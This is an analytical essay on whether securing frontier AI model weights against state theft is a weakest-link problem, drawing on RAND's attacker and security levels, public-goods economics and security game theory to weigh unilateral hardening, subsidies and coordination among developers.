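# Weakest-link security and attacker displacement among frontier AI developers

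## The argument and what it needs to be true

Frontier developers are the few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that train AI models at or near the highest level of ability yet reached. Each keeps its models as files on servers, and a foreign intelligence service that copied one of those files would have the model too. The weakest-link argument starts from the fact that several developers hold models of similar ability, so the service can choose which one to steal from. If a thief can always turn to the least protected developer, that developer's defenses decide whether the theft succeeds, and whatever its rivals spend on their own defenses may only divert the thief to another developer. Whether the argument is right affects how much one company should spend on security by itself, and whether governments or the companies together should strengthen every developer's defenses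 at once.

### What a thief would take

The file holds the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts, defines weights as the numbers that represent the strength of the connections inside a neural network. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model performs well, and afterwards they largely determine what it answers. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes.

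Model weights are expensive to produce but cheap to use. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organization RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Besides the weights, RAND listed only two things a thief would need, which are chips to run the model on and knowledge of its architecture (the layout of the network), which the weights may partly reveal.

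A spy could also target training methods, which researchers keep in their heads, laptops and chat messages. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares stealing these methods with stealing model weights. Stolen weights can be used immediately, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, but only if the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to build models.

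Selling public access to a stolen model would probably not be profitable, as Banerjee points out in *Dave Banerjee's Shortform*, so a state would more likely keep the model for its own use. Sella Nevo, whose team wrote the RAND study, described two such uses in a podcast interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. A state competing for economic and strategic position might get years ahead of where it would otherwise have been, or an attacker might want to do something terrible that the model makes easier.

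A developer whose model weights are stolen loses an investment, but much of the damage falls on others. Economists would call this external harm, and the developer has little financial reason to prevent it. Developers keep a model from doing harm mainly by training it to refuse dangerous requests and by monitoring how customers use it. A thief who runs the model on private machines escapes the monitoring and can train the refusals away. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, says the thief could then pass the altered model on to others, and warns that a theft could erase years of national advantage and worsen the race between countries. Bengio and colleagues note that the thief would also not have to worry about the reputation, lawsuits and customers that now give companies a reason to be careful. Nevo's most acute concern in 2024 was biological weapons, and a model that can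 help somebody kill on a large scale can still do so after its developer has released a better one.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defenses

Whether a developer is well protected depends on who is attacking it. RAND therefore sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It matched each class with a security level, SL1 to SL5.

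| Attacker class | Resources behind one operation | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some security experience, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: likely stops amateurs |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: likely stops most opportunistic attacks by professionals |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; also insiders, such as a senior researcher | SL3: likely stops crime syndicates and insiders |
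| OC4 | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state help such as legal cover and intercepted communications | SL4: likely stops most standard operations by leading state services |
| OC5 | A thousand specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

State attackers belong mostly in the last two rows. The number of independent security layers required doubles at each level, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and that developers would likely need help from national security agencies to reach it.

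The top of the scale is also less certain than it looks in a table. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

### The public record on theft

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Two earlier leaks come closest, though neither looks like theft by a state. In 2023 somebody published the weights of Meta's Llama model, but Meta was already giving them to nearly anyone who asked and planned to release them anyway. RAND counts the leak of a model from Mistral, which came to light in January 2024, as arguably a second case.

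In 2026 the US government accused Chinese companies of taking American AI through distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. This copies much of the other model's ability without taking its weight file. In April, Yusuf Mahmood's testimony to a House committee cited a February memo in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distillation. The think tank CNAS (2026) quotes a White House memorandum of April 23 that described deliberate "industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities, most of them based in China.

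On September 8, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. MeriTalk reported that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, from models including Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The agencies thought the Chinese government was likely aware of the extraction, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

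The lack of a confirmed weight theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. But there is no public case of a state choosing between two AI developers and stealing the weights of one, so researchers can't study what decided such a choice. Testing the weakest-link argument therefore requires looking for evidence on each of its premises separately.

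### The argument in steps

1. Several frontier developers hold weights of similar ability.
2. A state attacker wants one such set of weights and does not much care whose.
3. Some developers protect their weights less well than others, and the attacker can find out which.
4. The attacker robs the least protected developer and, having what it wanted, leaves the others alone.
5. If a better-protected developer adds more security, the attacker's plan stays the same. If the least protected one does, the attacker turns to the next easiest target.
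6. The public suffers about the same harm whichever developer loses its weights.
7. So unilateral hardening, where one developer strengthens its security with no assurance that rivals will follow, buys the public little. The exception is hardening by the least protected developer, and even that helps only up to the level of the next weakest.

People often merge two claims that can each be true without the other. The first is that only the lowest level of protection matters. The second is that attacks move to other targets when one becomes harder to attack, which criminologists call displacement.

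Suppose a state has targeted the weak developer from the start. If a stronger developer then improves its security, no attack is displaced, but the lowest level of security still determines the outcome, and the extra spending doesn't benefit the public. Now suppose the state was targeting the strong developer, perhaps because its model is better, and a new defense displaces the attack to the weak one. The defense still does some good, because the state gets a worse model, gets it later, or sometimes gives up. Evidence that burglars move to other houses would therefore not prove that only the worst lock matters. One would also need to know how many of them move and what they steal there.

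Security people also use "weakest link" to mean a careless supplier through which a thief reaches a careful company. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* recounts how Chinese spies gained access to the designs of an American fighter jet by breaking into less secure firms on the project and working onward from there. Those spies were after the same designs whichever firm they entered through, whereas the argument about AI developers concerns rival companies that hold separate targets, any one of which might satisfy an attacker.

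### Five conditions

The argument needs five things to be true, and some of them are much easier to believe than others.

Rival developers must hold weights that are about equally useful to the attacker. If one developer's model is far ahead, a state that wants the best will accept the extra difficulty of stealing it, even if other developers have weaker security. Tests that compare models' abilities are the most direct evidence on this, but they mostly cover publicly available models. A state may care more about the unreleased models that companies run internally, which outsiders have a hard time comparing. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* treats those models as the real risk. The distillation campaigns offer weaker evidence. The Chinese companies drew on the models of at least four American developers when they could have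 used just one, which suggests that the models were not perfect substitutes. But querying a chatbot is cheap, so the companies may have had no reason to choose.

The argument requires protection to differ between developers, and it seems to. Bengio and colleagues report that some companies commit to securing their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitment. The main evidence for this difference is the companies' own documents. The difference also has to matter to the attacker. If one developer is at SL2 and another at SL3, a top-priority state operation could probably get into either, so calling the first one the weak link explains very little. The argument is strong only once some developers could stop a state, or at least seriously slow it down, and others could not.

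The attacker must be able to tell which developer is weaker. Developers keep many details of their defenses secret, so an intelligence service may have to guess. Field studies of crime and terrorism are useful here because they can compare protection that attackers see with protection that they don't. Game-theoretic models also help by showing how an attacker's choice changes with what it knows.

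A state can also find out by trying. In the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019, a group that investigators tied to Russia's foreign intelligence service planted a backdoor in a software update that 18,000 organizations installed. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the group chose more than 200 of them to exploit only after they had installed the update.

Those 200 are also a problem for the condition that the attacker has reason to stop after one success. As stated, this is the hardest of the five conditions to accept. Under the RAND definition that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce, the most cyber-capable states can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year. A service with that capacity could target every frontier developer at once, and a strong defense at any one of them would then deny it something.

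Whether a state stops after stealing one model depends on what it wants. One model may be enough for a single act of misuse, but a state that wants to keep pace with American industry will also want next year's model. Stopping is more plausible for OC5 operations, since these are the few that a state puts above all others, and even a rich intelligence service may have to choose where to use one. The records of state hacking groups and of Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project show what states did after first gaining access.

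Finally, much of the harm from a theft must be external, meaning that it falls on people outside the company that was robbed. If a theft hurt only that company, the public would have little stake in whether a developer pushed the thief toward a rival. The developer would have got the protection it paid for, and the rival could decide for itself whether to spend more on security. When the external harm is large, the same move protects one company but leaves everyone else about as exposed as before. A company that counts only its own losses will also tend to spend too little on security, even if it has no rivals. Evidence about what people could do with a stolen model shows how large the external harm is, and economic theory explains how that harm affects each company's incentive to spend.

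## Economic theory of weakest-link and best-shot protection

Whether one company's security spending protects others depends on how the companies' efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer examined this problem in a 1983 paper about Anarchia, an imaginary circular island prone to flooding, where each landowner decides how high to build the dike on one stretch of coast. A single low stretch lets in enough water to flood the whole island, as the blog post *Flooding and the weak link game* (2012) explains, so a high dike next to a low one is wasted effort.

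### Three rules for combining efforts

Safety from floods is a public good on Hirshleifer's imaginary island of Anarchia, because everyone there benefits however much they contributed. Hirshleifer compared the standard theory, in which the sum of all contributions sets the level of a public good, with two other rules. The smallest contribution sets the level of a weakest-link good, such as the island's dike, and the largest sets the level of a best-shot good. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, give the best-shot example of research in which the largest effort makes the breakthrough for everybody.

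Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the three rules to the reliability and security of computer systems. In his model, party i gains a value vᵢ if the system holds, and each unit of its effort xᵢ costs it cᵢ. Its payoff is therefore

P(F) × vᵢ − cᵢ × xᵢ

where F is the combined effort (the sum, the minimum or the maximum of all the xᵢ) and P(F) is the chance that the system holds. More effort raises that chance, but each further unit adds less than the one before. A party whose own effort alone decided the outcome would stop once another unit cost more than it returned. The higher its ratio of benefit to cost, vᵢ/cᵢ, the later it would stop.

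### Who pays under each rule

Some invented numbers make the differences easier to see. Suppose a state is certain to steal a model if nobody spends anything on security, and each $100 million that counts toward the combined effort halves the remaining chance of theft. Companies A, B and C would lose $1.2 billion, $600 million and $300 million from a successful theft. This is what each successive $100 million is worth to them, in millions of dollars:

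| Company | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 300 | 150 | 75 |
| B | 300 | 150 | 75 | 38 |
| C | 150 | 75 | 38 | 19 |

If each developer's protection depended only on its own spending, A would spend $300 million, B $200 million and C $100 million. Beyond those amounts, another $100 million would return less than it cost.

When protection depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, A spends its $300 million and the others spend nothing, because a fourth $100 million is worth only $38 million to B and $19 million to C. Varian finds that, in general, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost makes all the effort and the others free ride.

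When only the largest effort counts, one company again pays for everything, but it doesn't have to be A. *Weak links, good shots and other public good games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2007) shows that Varian oversimplifies by treating this case as equivalent to the one where efforts add up. Suppose B has already spent $200 million. A can't build on B's effort, so it would have to spend a full $300 million to do better. The improvement would be worth only $150 million to A, so it leaves the spending to B. C could not end up paying alone, because its $100 million would leave a 50% chance of theft, and A would then pay $300 million for an improvement worth $450 million. Either A or B may therefore end up paying, and each has a reason to wait for the other.

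When protection depends only on the smallest effort, no company can free ride, because one that spends less than the others lowers its own protection along with theirs. Yet free riding is the problem people usually raise about AI. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, warn that companies may underinvest in safety because they can benefit from what others spend. This concern applies when efforts add up or when the best effort protects everyone. With a weakest-link good, a company holds back because it expects another to do less, which would make its own extra spending useless.

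### Many possible outcomes and one ceiling

In the example, C spends at most $100 million under the weakest-link rule, and A and B have no reason to spend more than C. But if A and B spend nothing, C should spend nothing too. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning no company can do better by changing its own spending alone.

If the companies can spend any amount, there are infinitely many equilibria, because every equal level of spending from zero up to the amount C would choose for itself is one. At any of these levels, a company that cuts its spending loses more in protection than it saves, and one that spends more gains nothing unless the others do too. No level above C's preferred amount is stable, because C cuts back and the others follow. Cornes and Hartley prove that, for any number of parties, the equilibria are exactly the common levels from zero up to the lowest of the parties'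 preferred levels.

Hirshleifer expected the islanders to reach the highest of these levels, since all of them prefer it. Varian offers some support for this. If the parties move in turn and can see earlier moves, the only equilibrium is the best one, because the first party knows that the next will match its level. Public and credible security commitments could do the same for AI developers. They would help the companies reach the highest of their possible levels, but that level could not exceed what the least motivated company wants.

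Secrecy about costs makes the best outcome harder to reach. Barbieri and Malueg's *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* studies parties who know their own costs but not each other's. There are again many equilibria, and even the best of them is inefficient. AI developers are probably closer to this case than to the islanders, who can see each other's dikes.

The number of companies also affects reliability. Varian shows that when costs differ between parties, a weakest-link system tends to become less reliable as more parties join, because each newcomer might be the one who finds protection most expensive. Reliability rises under a sum rule, because the newcomer might be the one who finds it cheapest.

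### Interchangeable weights and the case for subsidizing the weakest

If several developers hold equally useful models and a state wants only one, preventing the theft is close to a weakest-link good. The next dollar spent on security then does the most good at the least protected company, even if that company has the least to lose.

In the example, suppose all three companies raise their spending from $100 million to $200 million, which cuts the chance of theft from 50 to 25 percent. For the extra $100 million each spends, A gains $300 million of protection and B gains $150 million. C gains only $75 million, which is $25 million less than it would spend, so it would refuse. But if A covered $30 million of C's bill, A would still gain $170 million overall, and B and C would be better off too.

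A cash gift would not lead C to spend more on security. C's second $100 million of security spending would still return only $75 million, so C would spend the gift on something else. A has to make security cheaper for C, for instance by paying part of the bill once the work is done or by lending engineers. However, C might neglect its security to attract the subsidy.

The example also makes the idea look better than it is by assuming that A loses $1.2 billion whichever company the thief robs. That would be reasonable on Anarchia, where everyone's land floods together. An AI developer, however, keeps its own weights when a rival's are stolen. It may face a new competitor or a more dangerous world, but it loses less than it would if its own weights were stolen. If a theft at C costs A only $100 million, C's upgrade is worth $25 million to A, and a payment of $30 million no longer makes sense.

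The same difference means that strong developers won't necessarily reduce their security to the level of the weakest. A company still has its own investment to protect, and it will spend money to make a thief go elsewhere. So the theory doesn't predict that AI developers will spend equally on security.

Varian's model leaves out external harm. When all the parties are identical, he finds that the best weakest-link equilibrium is also the social optimum, so a government can improve the outcome only by helping the parties coordinate. This is no longer true once a theft harms other people. In the example, the best level for the three companies as a group is $200 million each. Adding $10 billion of harm to the public raises the best level to $500 million each. C's upgrade from $100 million to $200 million would be worth $2.5 billion to the public, far more than to A or B, which makes the government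 a more natural source of the subsidy than a competitor.

A legal standard is the other way to raise the minimum. Varian considers a negligence rule, under which a court sets a level of due care and a party that falls below it must pay for the others' losses if the system fails. Suppose the standard is $200 million. If C spends only $100 million, a theft has a 50 percent chance of succeeding. C would then owe the other two $1.8 billion, so its expected liability is $900 million. Spending another $100 million to meet the standard would cost C much less. The standard also gives everyone a common target, which helps them settle on one of the many equilibria. But a court that counted only the companies' losses would set the standard too low.

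Much of this arithmetic assumes that each dollar buys less protection than the one before, which may be wrong when the attacker is a state. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research suggesting that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated and best-resourced attackers. If so, the first few hundred million dollars a company spends might not stop such an attacker at all, and most of the benefit might come only at a much higher level of spending. A small subsidy to the weakest developer would then accomplish nothing against the attackers that matter most, and a government would have to pay for everything needed to reach that level or look for another remedy.

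### When extra effort by the strong still counts

Strict weakest-link goods are rare in practice. Arce and Sandler think weaker-link goods, which Richard Cornes described in 1993, are more common. In a weaker-link good, the smallest contribution still has the largest effect, but additional effort by the others also adds some protection. On Anarchia, hills might stop water that comes over one low stretch from reaching every farm. Similarly, if AI developers' models differed in quality, protecting the best one would still limit what the state could obtain.

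Arce and Sandler illustrate the weaker-link case with two parties that can each contribute zero, one or two units, at a cost of 2 per unit. If one party contributes one unit and the other contributes nothing, each gets a benefit of 2. A second unit from the same party raises each party's benefit to 3, while a first unit from the other party raises it to 4. The next dollar should still go to the weaker party, but spending on the stronger one also brings some benefit, unlike in the weakest-link case.

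But this also brings back free riding. In a second version of their game, a single unit from one party gives each a benefit of 3, and further units add less. The only stable outcomes, setting aside random choices, have one party contributing a unit and the other nothing, for net gains of 1 and 3. Each would gain 4 if both contributed two units, but either could then do better by cutting back. If A's security partly makes up for C's weakness, C has a reason to leave the work to A.

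Cornes and Hartley put the whole range of cases into one formula. With contributions g₁ to gₙ, and leaving out the weights they allow for each party, the shared level is

G = (g₁^ρ + … + gₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is 1, the contributions add up. As ρ falls toward minus infinity, G approaches the smallest contribution, and as ρ rises toward plus infinity, it approaches the largest. When ρ is below 1, they prove that there is just one equilibrium under fairly ordinary assumptions about preferences, so the weaker-link case avoids the problem of choosing among infinitely many equilibria.

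Cornes and Hartley examine how the equilibrium changes as ρ falls and the game approaches a true weakest link. For identical parties, it does not generally approach the best equilibrium, as Hirshleifer expected it would, and it gets worse as the group grows. In one of their examples, where private spending and the shared good carry equal weight, each party would give half its income if its own contribution determined the outcome. In the limit, each gives a quarter of its income when there are three parties and a tenth when there are nine. Each gives less because its own contribution has less effect. When three parties contribute equally in a game very close to the weakest link, an extra dollar from one of them raises the shared level by only about a third of a dollar.

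### Detecting an intruder's tools

By contrast, detection is close to a best-shot good, because the first discovery can protect everyone. If one developer finds the malicious software or the servers that a state is using, it can tell the others what to look for.

Suppose a state runs one campaign against three developers, whose chances of detecting it are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. If all three relied on the best detector alone, the chance that they would learn of the campaign would be 0.5. If every developer shares what it finds, the campaign stays hidden only when all three miss it. With independent chances, the probability that at least one detects it is

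1 − (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.64

The extra 0.14 comes from campaigns that the best detector misses and one of the others catches. Arce and Sandler would call this a better-shot good, in which the largest effort matters most but smaller efforts also contribute. They give the two polio vaccines as an example, since the second-best vaccine had its own benefits.

The least protected developer gains most from sharing. Its chance of detecting the intruder alone is 0.1, but with the others' warnings its chance of learning about the campaign is 0.64. The next improvement in detection, however, should usually go to the strongest developer. Increasing its chance from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the group's chance to 0.712, while increasing the weakest developer's from 0.1 to 0.2 raises it only to 0.68. This comparison assumes the two improvements cost the same, but catching another tenth of campaigns may be much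 more expensive for a company that already catches half.

All of these figures assume that the state uses the same tools against all three developers. If it attacks only the least protected one, the other two have nothing to detect, and the chance of detection returns to 0.1. The example also assumes that a warning arrives before the weights are stolen. If the developers buy their monitoring from the same supplier, they may all miss the same attacks, and the pooled chance of detection could fall from 0.64 toward 0.5.

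With best-shot goods, it can even make sense to subsidize the stronger party. Cornes and Hartley give an example with two equal parties, in which one pays for the whole good and gets a payoff of 16 while the other gets 32. If the party that expects to pay gives half its income to the other, the other becomes the only one willing to provide the good, and provides more of it. The payoffs rise to 24 and 36. Similarly, a small AI developer might do better to help fund a larger company's team of investigators than to build a poor one of its own, as long as the larger company shares what it finds.

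### Contagion and an attacker's choice

Companies can also endanger each other by passing a threat along. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, give the example of airlines deciding whether to screen luggage. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't. They cite the 1988 bombing of Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie. Somebody checked in the bomb in Malta, and nobody inspected it in Frankfurt or in London, where it was loaded onto the plane.

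In their example with two airlines, a lost plane costs 1,000 and screening costs 185. An airline that doesn't screen has a 0.2 chance of losing a plane to a bag it checked in itself. If the other airline doesn't screen, there is also a 0.1 chance of losing a plane to a bag transferred from that airline. When the other airline screens, screening is worthwhile because it costs 185 and removes an expected loss of 200. When the other airline doesn't screen, screening brings the total expected cost to 285, made up of the 185 for screening and an expected loss of 100 from transferred bags. Not screening has an expected cost of 280, so the airline doesn't screen. Both airlines can therefore end up not screening, at an expected cost of 280 each, even though each would pay only 185 if both screened.

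The incentive to protect is weaker in computer networks, because one infected machine can infect all the others, whereas a bomb explodes only once. With the same chances and losses, protecting one of two computers is worth 180 when the other is unprotected. Under Kunreuther and Heal's formula for networks, that value falls to about 77 with nine unprotected others, and it approaches zero as the network grows.

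Contagion can be cheap to remedy. A subsidy of 6 would persuade one airline to screen regardless of what the other did. The other would then find screening worthwhile without a subsidy, so a payment of 6 would save the two airlines a combined 190. Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, extend the model to parties with different costs and risks, and work out when a change by some of them leads the rest to follow.

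An airline that screens its bags makes other airlines safer, but Kunreuther and Heal also describe a case in which one party's protection makes others less safe. A burglar chooses among ten identical houses, so each has a one in ten chance of being the target. When one owner installs an alarm and puts up a sign announcing it, the chance for each of the others rises to one in nine.

Under contagion, a company gains less from its own security when a neighbor is careless, whereas when a burglar chooses his target, each new alarm gives the remaining owners more reason to buy one. In Kunreuther and Heal's version, the alarms always work, so the burglar steals nothing if everybody buys one. If a state can defeat any developer's defenses with enough effort, the developers might all keep spending to stay ahead of one another while the state still steals a model.

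Frontier developers could face both weakest-link risk and attacker displacement. If several of them use the same supplier or contractor, an intruder at one company could reach another through it. Spending on that supplier's security would protect all of its customers, whereas spending the same money on one developer's own servers might lead a thief to target another developer instead.

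## Models of an attacker who chooses among developers

A state would look for the target most worth attacking, whereas the burglar in Kunreuther and Heal's example picks at random among the houses without alarms. Game theorists usually represent a choice like the state's with a Stackelberg security game, in which a defender first decides how well to protect each of several targets, and an attacker then sees the protection and picks one. If target i is worth aᵢ to the attacker and an attack on it would succeed with probability pᵢ, the attacker picks the target with the highest aᵢ × pᵢ.

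Such games have been used for dog patrols at Los Angeles airport and for scheduling US air marshals, as *Multidefender Security Games* (Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik, 2015) notes. In both, a single defender protects all the targets. Each AI developer protects only its own weights, so a game that represents them needs several defenders who make their choices separately before the attacker moves.

### One attack on three developers

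Suppose a state would steal a developer's model weights with probability 0.6 if it targeted developer A, 0.5 if it targeted B, and 0.7 if it targeted C. The three models are equally useful to the state, and it will make one attempt. It therefore targets C, and the overall risk (the chance that it steals at least one model) is 0.7.

If A improves its security enough to cut its figure to 0.1, the state still targets C and the overall risk to the public stays at 0.7. If C makes that cut instead, the state targets A, so C's chance of losing its weights falls from 0.7 to zero but the overall risk falls only to 0.6. If all three developers cut their figures to 0.1, the overall risk also falls to 0.1.

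With one attack, unilateral hardening benefits the public only by the amount it lowers the highest aᵢ × pᵢ. Only the developer the state would target can lower it. Once C gets just below 0.6, hardening it further helps the public only if A improves too.

This assumes that the state will always attack somebody. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) also considers an attacker who would give up other uses of its resources by attacking, or who fears retaliation. Suppose the state attacks only if its chance of success is above 0.65. C can then prevent the theft altogether by cutting the state's chance of success against it from 0.7 to 0.64, because the chances against A and B are already below the threshold. If the threshold were 0.55, A would have to improve slightly as well. Anything that gives the state more to lose by attacking can therefore make a small improvement by the weakest developer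 much more valuable.

### When one model is worth more

Now suppose A's model is worth twice as much to the state as either of the others. A's score is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, against 0.5 for B and 0.7 for C, so the state targets A even though C is easier to rob. A's spending now helps the public, but only until A's risk falls to 0.35, where its score equals C's. Below that, the state attacks C instead.

If the theft of A's model would also do the public twice as much harm, the expected harm falls from 1.2 to 0.7 and then stays there however much more A spends. But the harm to the public may not be proportional to the model's value to the state. The state might want A's model for its commercial value, while all three models could give the same help to somebody building a biological weapon. The expected harm to the public would then depend only on the chance that the state steals one of them. If an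 attack on A would succeed with probability 0.36, the state attacks A. If A lowers that probability to 0.34, the state attacks C instead and succeeds with probability 0.7, so A's improvement nearly doubles the chance of a theft.

Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007) found the same effect with a more general model in *Choosing What to Protect*, the full version of the work Bier had summarized two years earlier. In their model, a single defender protects every target but doesn't know how the attacker values them. The defender sometimes prefers to leave one location more vulnerable even when it could make that location safer for free. Bier calls a target "too secure" when it deflects too much risk onto others.

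Improving C's security would avoid this problem better than weakening A's. If C's figure were 0.1, A could lower its own to 0.25 before the attack moved to B, and if B's were also 0.1, it could go as low as 0.05. A government paying for protection at all three developers would therefore have good reason to improve security at B and C before asking A for its last improvements.

Bier gives a similar example about buildings. Suppose a very expensive technology makes a building invulnerable to terrorists, and only the owners of buildings with more than 100 stories buy it. If terrorists are content to attack a 99-story building, those owners gain a lot but the public gains very little. For AI, the public's gain from protecting only the best model depends largely on how close the second-best model is to it.

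### Why separate defenders protect too much

The basic model of Lou and colleagues has n defenders with one target each. A defender loses v if an attack on its target succeeds, and full protection costs c. A defender can also buy partial protection, so that spending half of c stops an attack half the time. The attacker hits the least protected target and chooses at random if several are tied.

Suppose all the defenders start with the same partial protection, so each has a 1 in n chance of being the target. Any one of them can avoid the attack by adding slightly more protection. The others can do the same, so protection keeps rising until everyone is fully protected. If v is at least as large as c, nobody will then cut back, because the attacker would target whoever did.

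A single owner of all the targets would behave differently, protecting none of them and accepting the loss if nc is larger than v. One attack can cost this owner at most v, whereas protecting every target costs nc. Protecting only some would just move the attack to the others.

Economists measure this kind of waste with the price of anarchy, which here is the total cost when the defenders choose separately divided by the lowest total cost they could achieve together. Suppose three developers would each lose $1 billion from a theft, and full protection costs $500 million each. They spend $1.5 billion to avoid a single loss of $1 billion, so the price of anarchy is 1.5. With ten such developers it is 5. Lou and colleagues show that the price of anarchy grows in proportion to the number of defenders, except when protection is so cheap that protecting everyone is the best choice.

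If full protection costs more than a defender could lose, the game has no equilibrium. When everyone has full protection, each defender would rather save the money, but at any lower level each would rather spend slightly more than the others. Lou and colleagues predict the most nearly stable outcome, in which everyone buys a fraction v/c of full protection, where v is the possible loss and c is the price of full protection. If the loss is $1 billion and the price is $2 billion, each defender buys half of full protection.

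Spreading the weights over several sites lowers the level of protection, since the state can also choose among one company's data centers. If each defender has k sites, full protection is an equilibrium only when v, the defender's loss from a successful attack, is at least kc, where c is the cost of fully protecting one site. By this reasoning, a developer that would lose $1 billion and needs $500 million to protect each of four sites would give each site only half of full protection.

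The price of anarchy no longer grows without limit if each defender also bears some loss on targets that the attacker leaves alone. With a loss of 1 on each of those targets and a protection cost of 1, it approaches 2 as the number of defenders grows. This is partly because the unavoidable losses increase both totals in the ratio, which lowers the ratio even though the amount that the defenders waste keeps growing.

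Bier calls the same process a "security race". Developers can enter one without wanting their rivals to suffer a theft, as long as they care much less about their rivals' losses than about their own. Bier suggests that the US Postal Service may have shifted some risk to private carriers such as Federal Express when it made the mail more secure. An insurer that covered many of the possible victims would have less reason to pay for protection that diverts attacks from one to another, because it would bear the loss whichever of them was attacked.

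*Nash Equilibria for Weakest Target Security Games with Heterogeneous Agents* (Johnson, Grossklags and colleagues, 2011) studies an attacker who always succeeds but attacks only the least protected computer. No fixed set of security spending levels is stable. A player who is ahead can save money by cutting back while staying ahead, and players tied at a positive level are all attacked despite their spending, so any of them could do better by spending nothing. If nobody spends anything, one player can escape attack by spending a little. In the equilibria that exist, players choose their spending at random.

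In the cheapest arrangement for the players as a group, which Johnson and colleagues call a "sacrificial lamb", the player with the least to lose takes the attack and the others spend just enough to be less exposed. With the losses from the earlier spending example, the lamb would be C, which stood to lose $300 million. If the theft also did $10 billion of harm to the public, this would be a terrible arrangement, because the companies would save money by ensuring that the state always had a model it could steal.

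### If developers could protect each other

*Stackelberg Security Games with Multiple Uncoordinated Defenders* (Gan, Elkind and Wooldridge, 2018) lets every defender put resources into any target. This would suit AI developers who could pay for a rival's security or lend it engineers. The paper compares protection to water in connected tanks, which settles at the same level in each. For A, B and C, a joint budget would go first to C until its risk fell to 0.6, then to C and A together until both reached 0.5, and then to all three.

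Defenders with different interests may not stick to this. If B would rather see the state rob C than A, perhaps because B has invested in A, B has a reason to withhold help from C. Gan and colleagues show that the game may have no exact equilibrium. However, as long as every defender wants every attack to fail, there is always an outcome from which nobody could gain more than a trivial amount by changing plans. In *Mechanism Design for Defense Coordination in Security Games* (2020), Gan, Elkind and colleagues looked for rules to help defenders coordinate, but could satisfy only some of the properties they wanted at once.

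### Private loss and harm to the public

In the basic model of Lou and colleagues, a theft hurts only the company robbed. Adding external harm changes what the developers ought to do but not what they do, because that harm falls on others. The table assumes three developers that would each lose $1 billion from a theft, and a state that attacks once.

| Cost of full protection per developer | Harm to the public from a theft | Predicted choice | Cheapest choice for society |
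|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | None | Full protection | No protection |
| $500 million | $10 billion | Full protection | Full protection |
| $2 billion | None | Half protection | No protection |
| $2 billion | $10 billion | Half protection | Full protection |

In the last row, the developers together spend $3 billion and leave a 50 percent chance of an $11 billion loss, for an expected cost of $8.5 billion. The public would be better off if they spent the $6 billion needed for full protection, even though $3 billion is already far too much when counting only the developers' own losses, since they could have accepted a single loss of $1 billion.

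The race between developers can therefore be good for the public. If the three companies chose their security jointly but still counted only their own losses, they would protect nothing in any of the four cases, because letting the state steal from one of them would cost less. Coordination among developers helps the public only if somebody makes them count the external harm, or if they coordinate on something other than spending less.

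Lou and colleagues also studied linked targets, where damage to one can spread to others. They simulated networks of 64 targets divided among one to 64 defenders, then repeated the exercise on parts of real power grids. When targets are linked, one defender's security protects its neighbors from damage that would have spread to them, but it also pushes the attacker toward them.

When damage rarely spread, the defenders mostly spent too much, especially if each had only one target. A defender with a single target always wants an attack to go elsewhere, while a defender with several gains little by pushing an attack from one of its targets to another nearby. When damage spread easily, the defenders mostly spent too little, and the underspending was worst with a moderate number of defenders. On the simulated networks, giving every target its own defender often brought spending back close to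 the best level.

*Contagion Risk and Network Design* (2015) also reports that an intelligent attacker can lead connected parties to spend too much or too little on security. Public harm from stolen weights should affect developers' spending much as contagion does in these models, because in both cases some of the benefit of a company's security goes to others.

For frontier AI, too little protection seems more likely than too much. The harm from a stolen model could be much larger than the developer's own loss, and stopping a leading state may cost more than any one developer would spend to protect itself. Secrecy about security also weakens the competition to be more secure than rivals. A company that doesn't know how secure its rivals are can't tell how much it must spend to stay ahead of them, and it gains little from being ahead if the state can't tell which companies are more secure.

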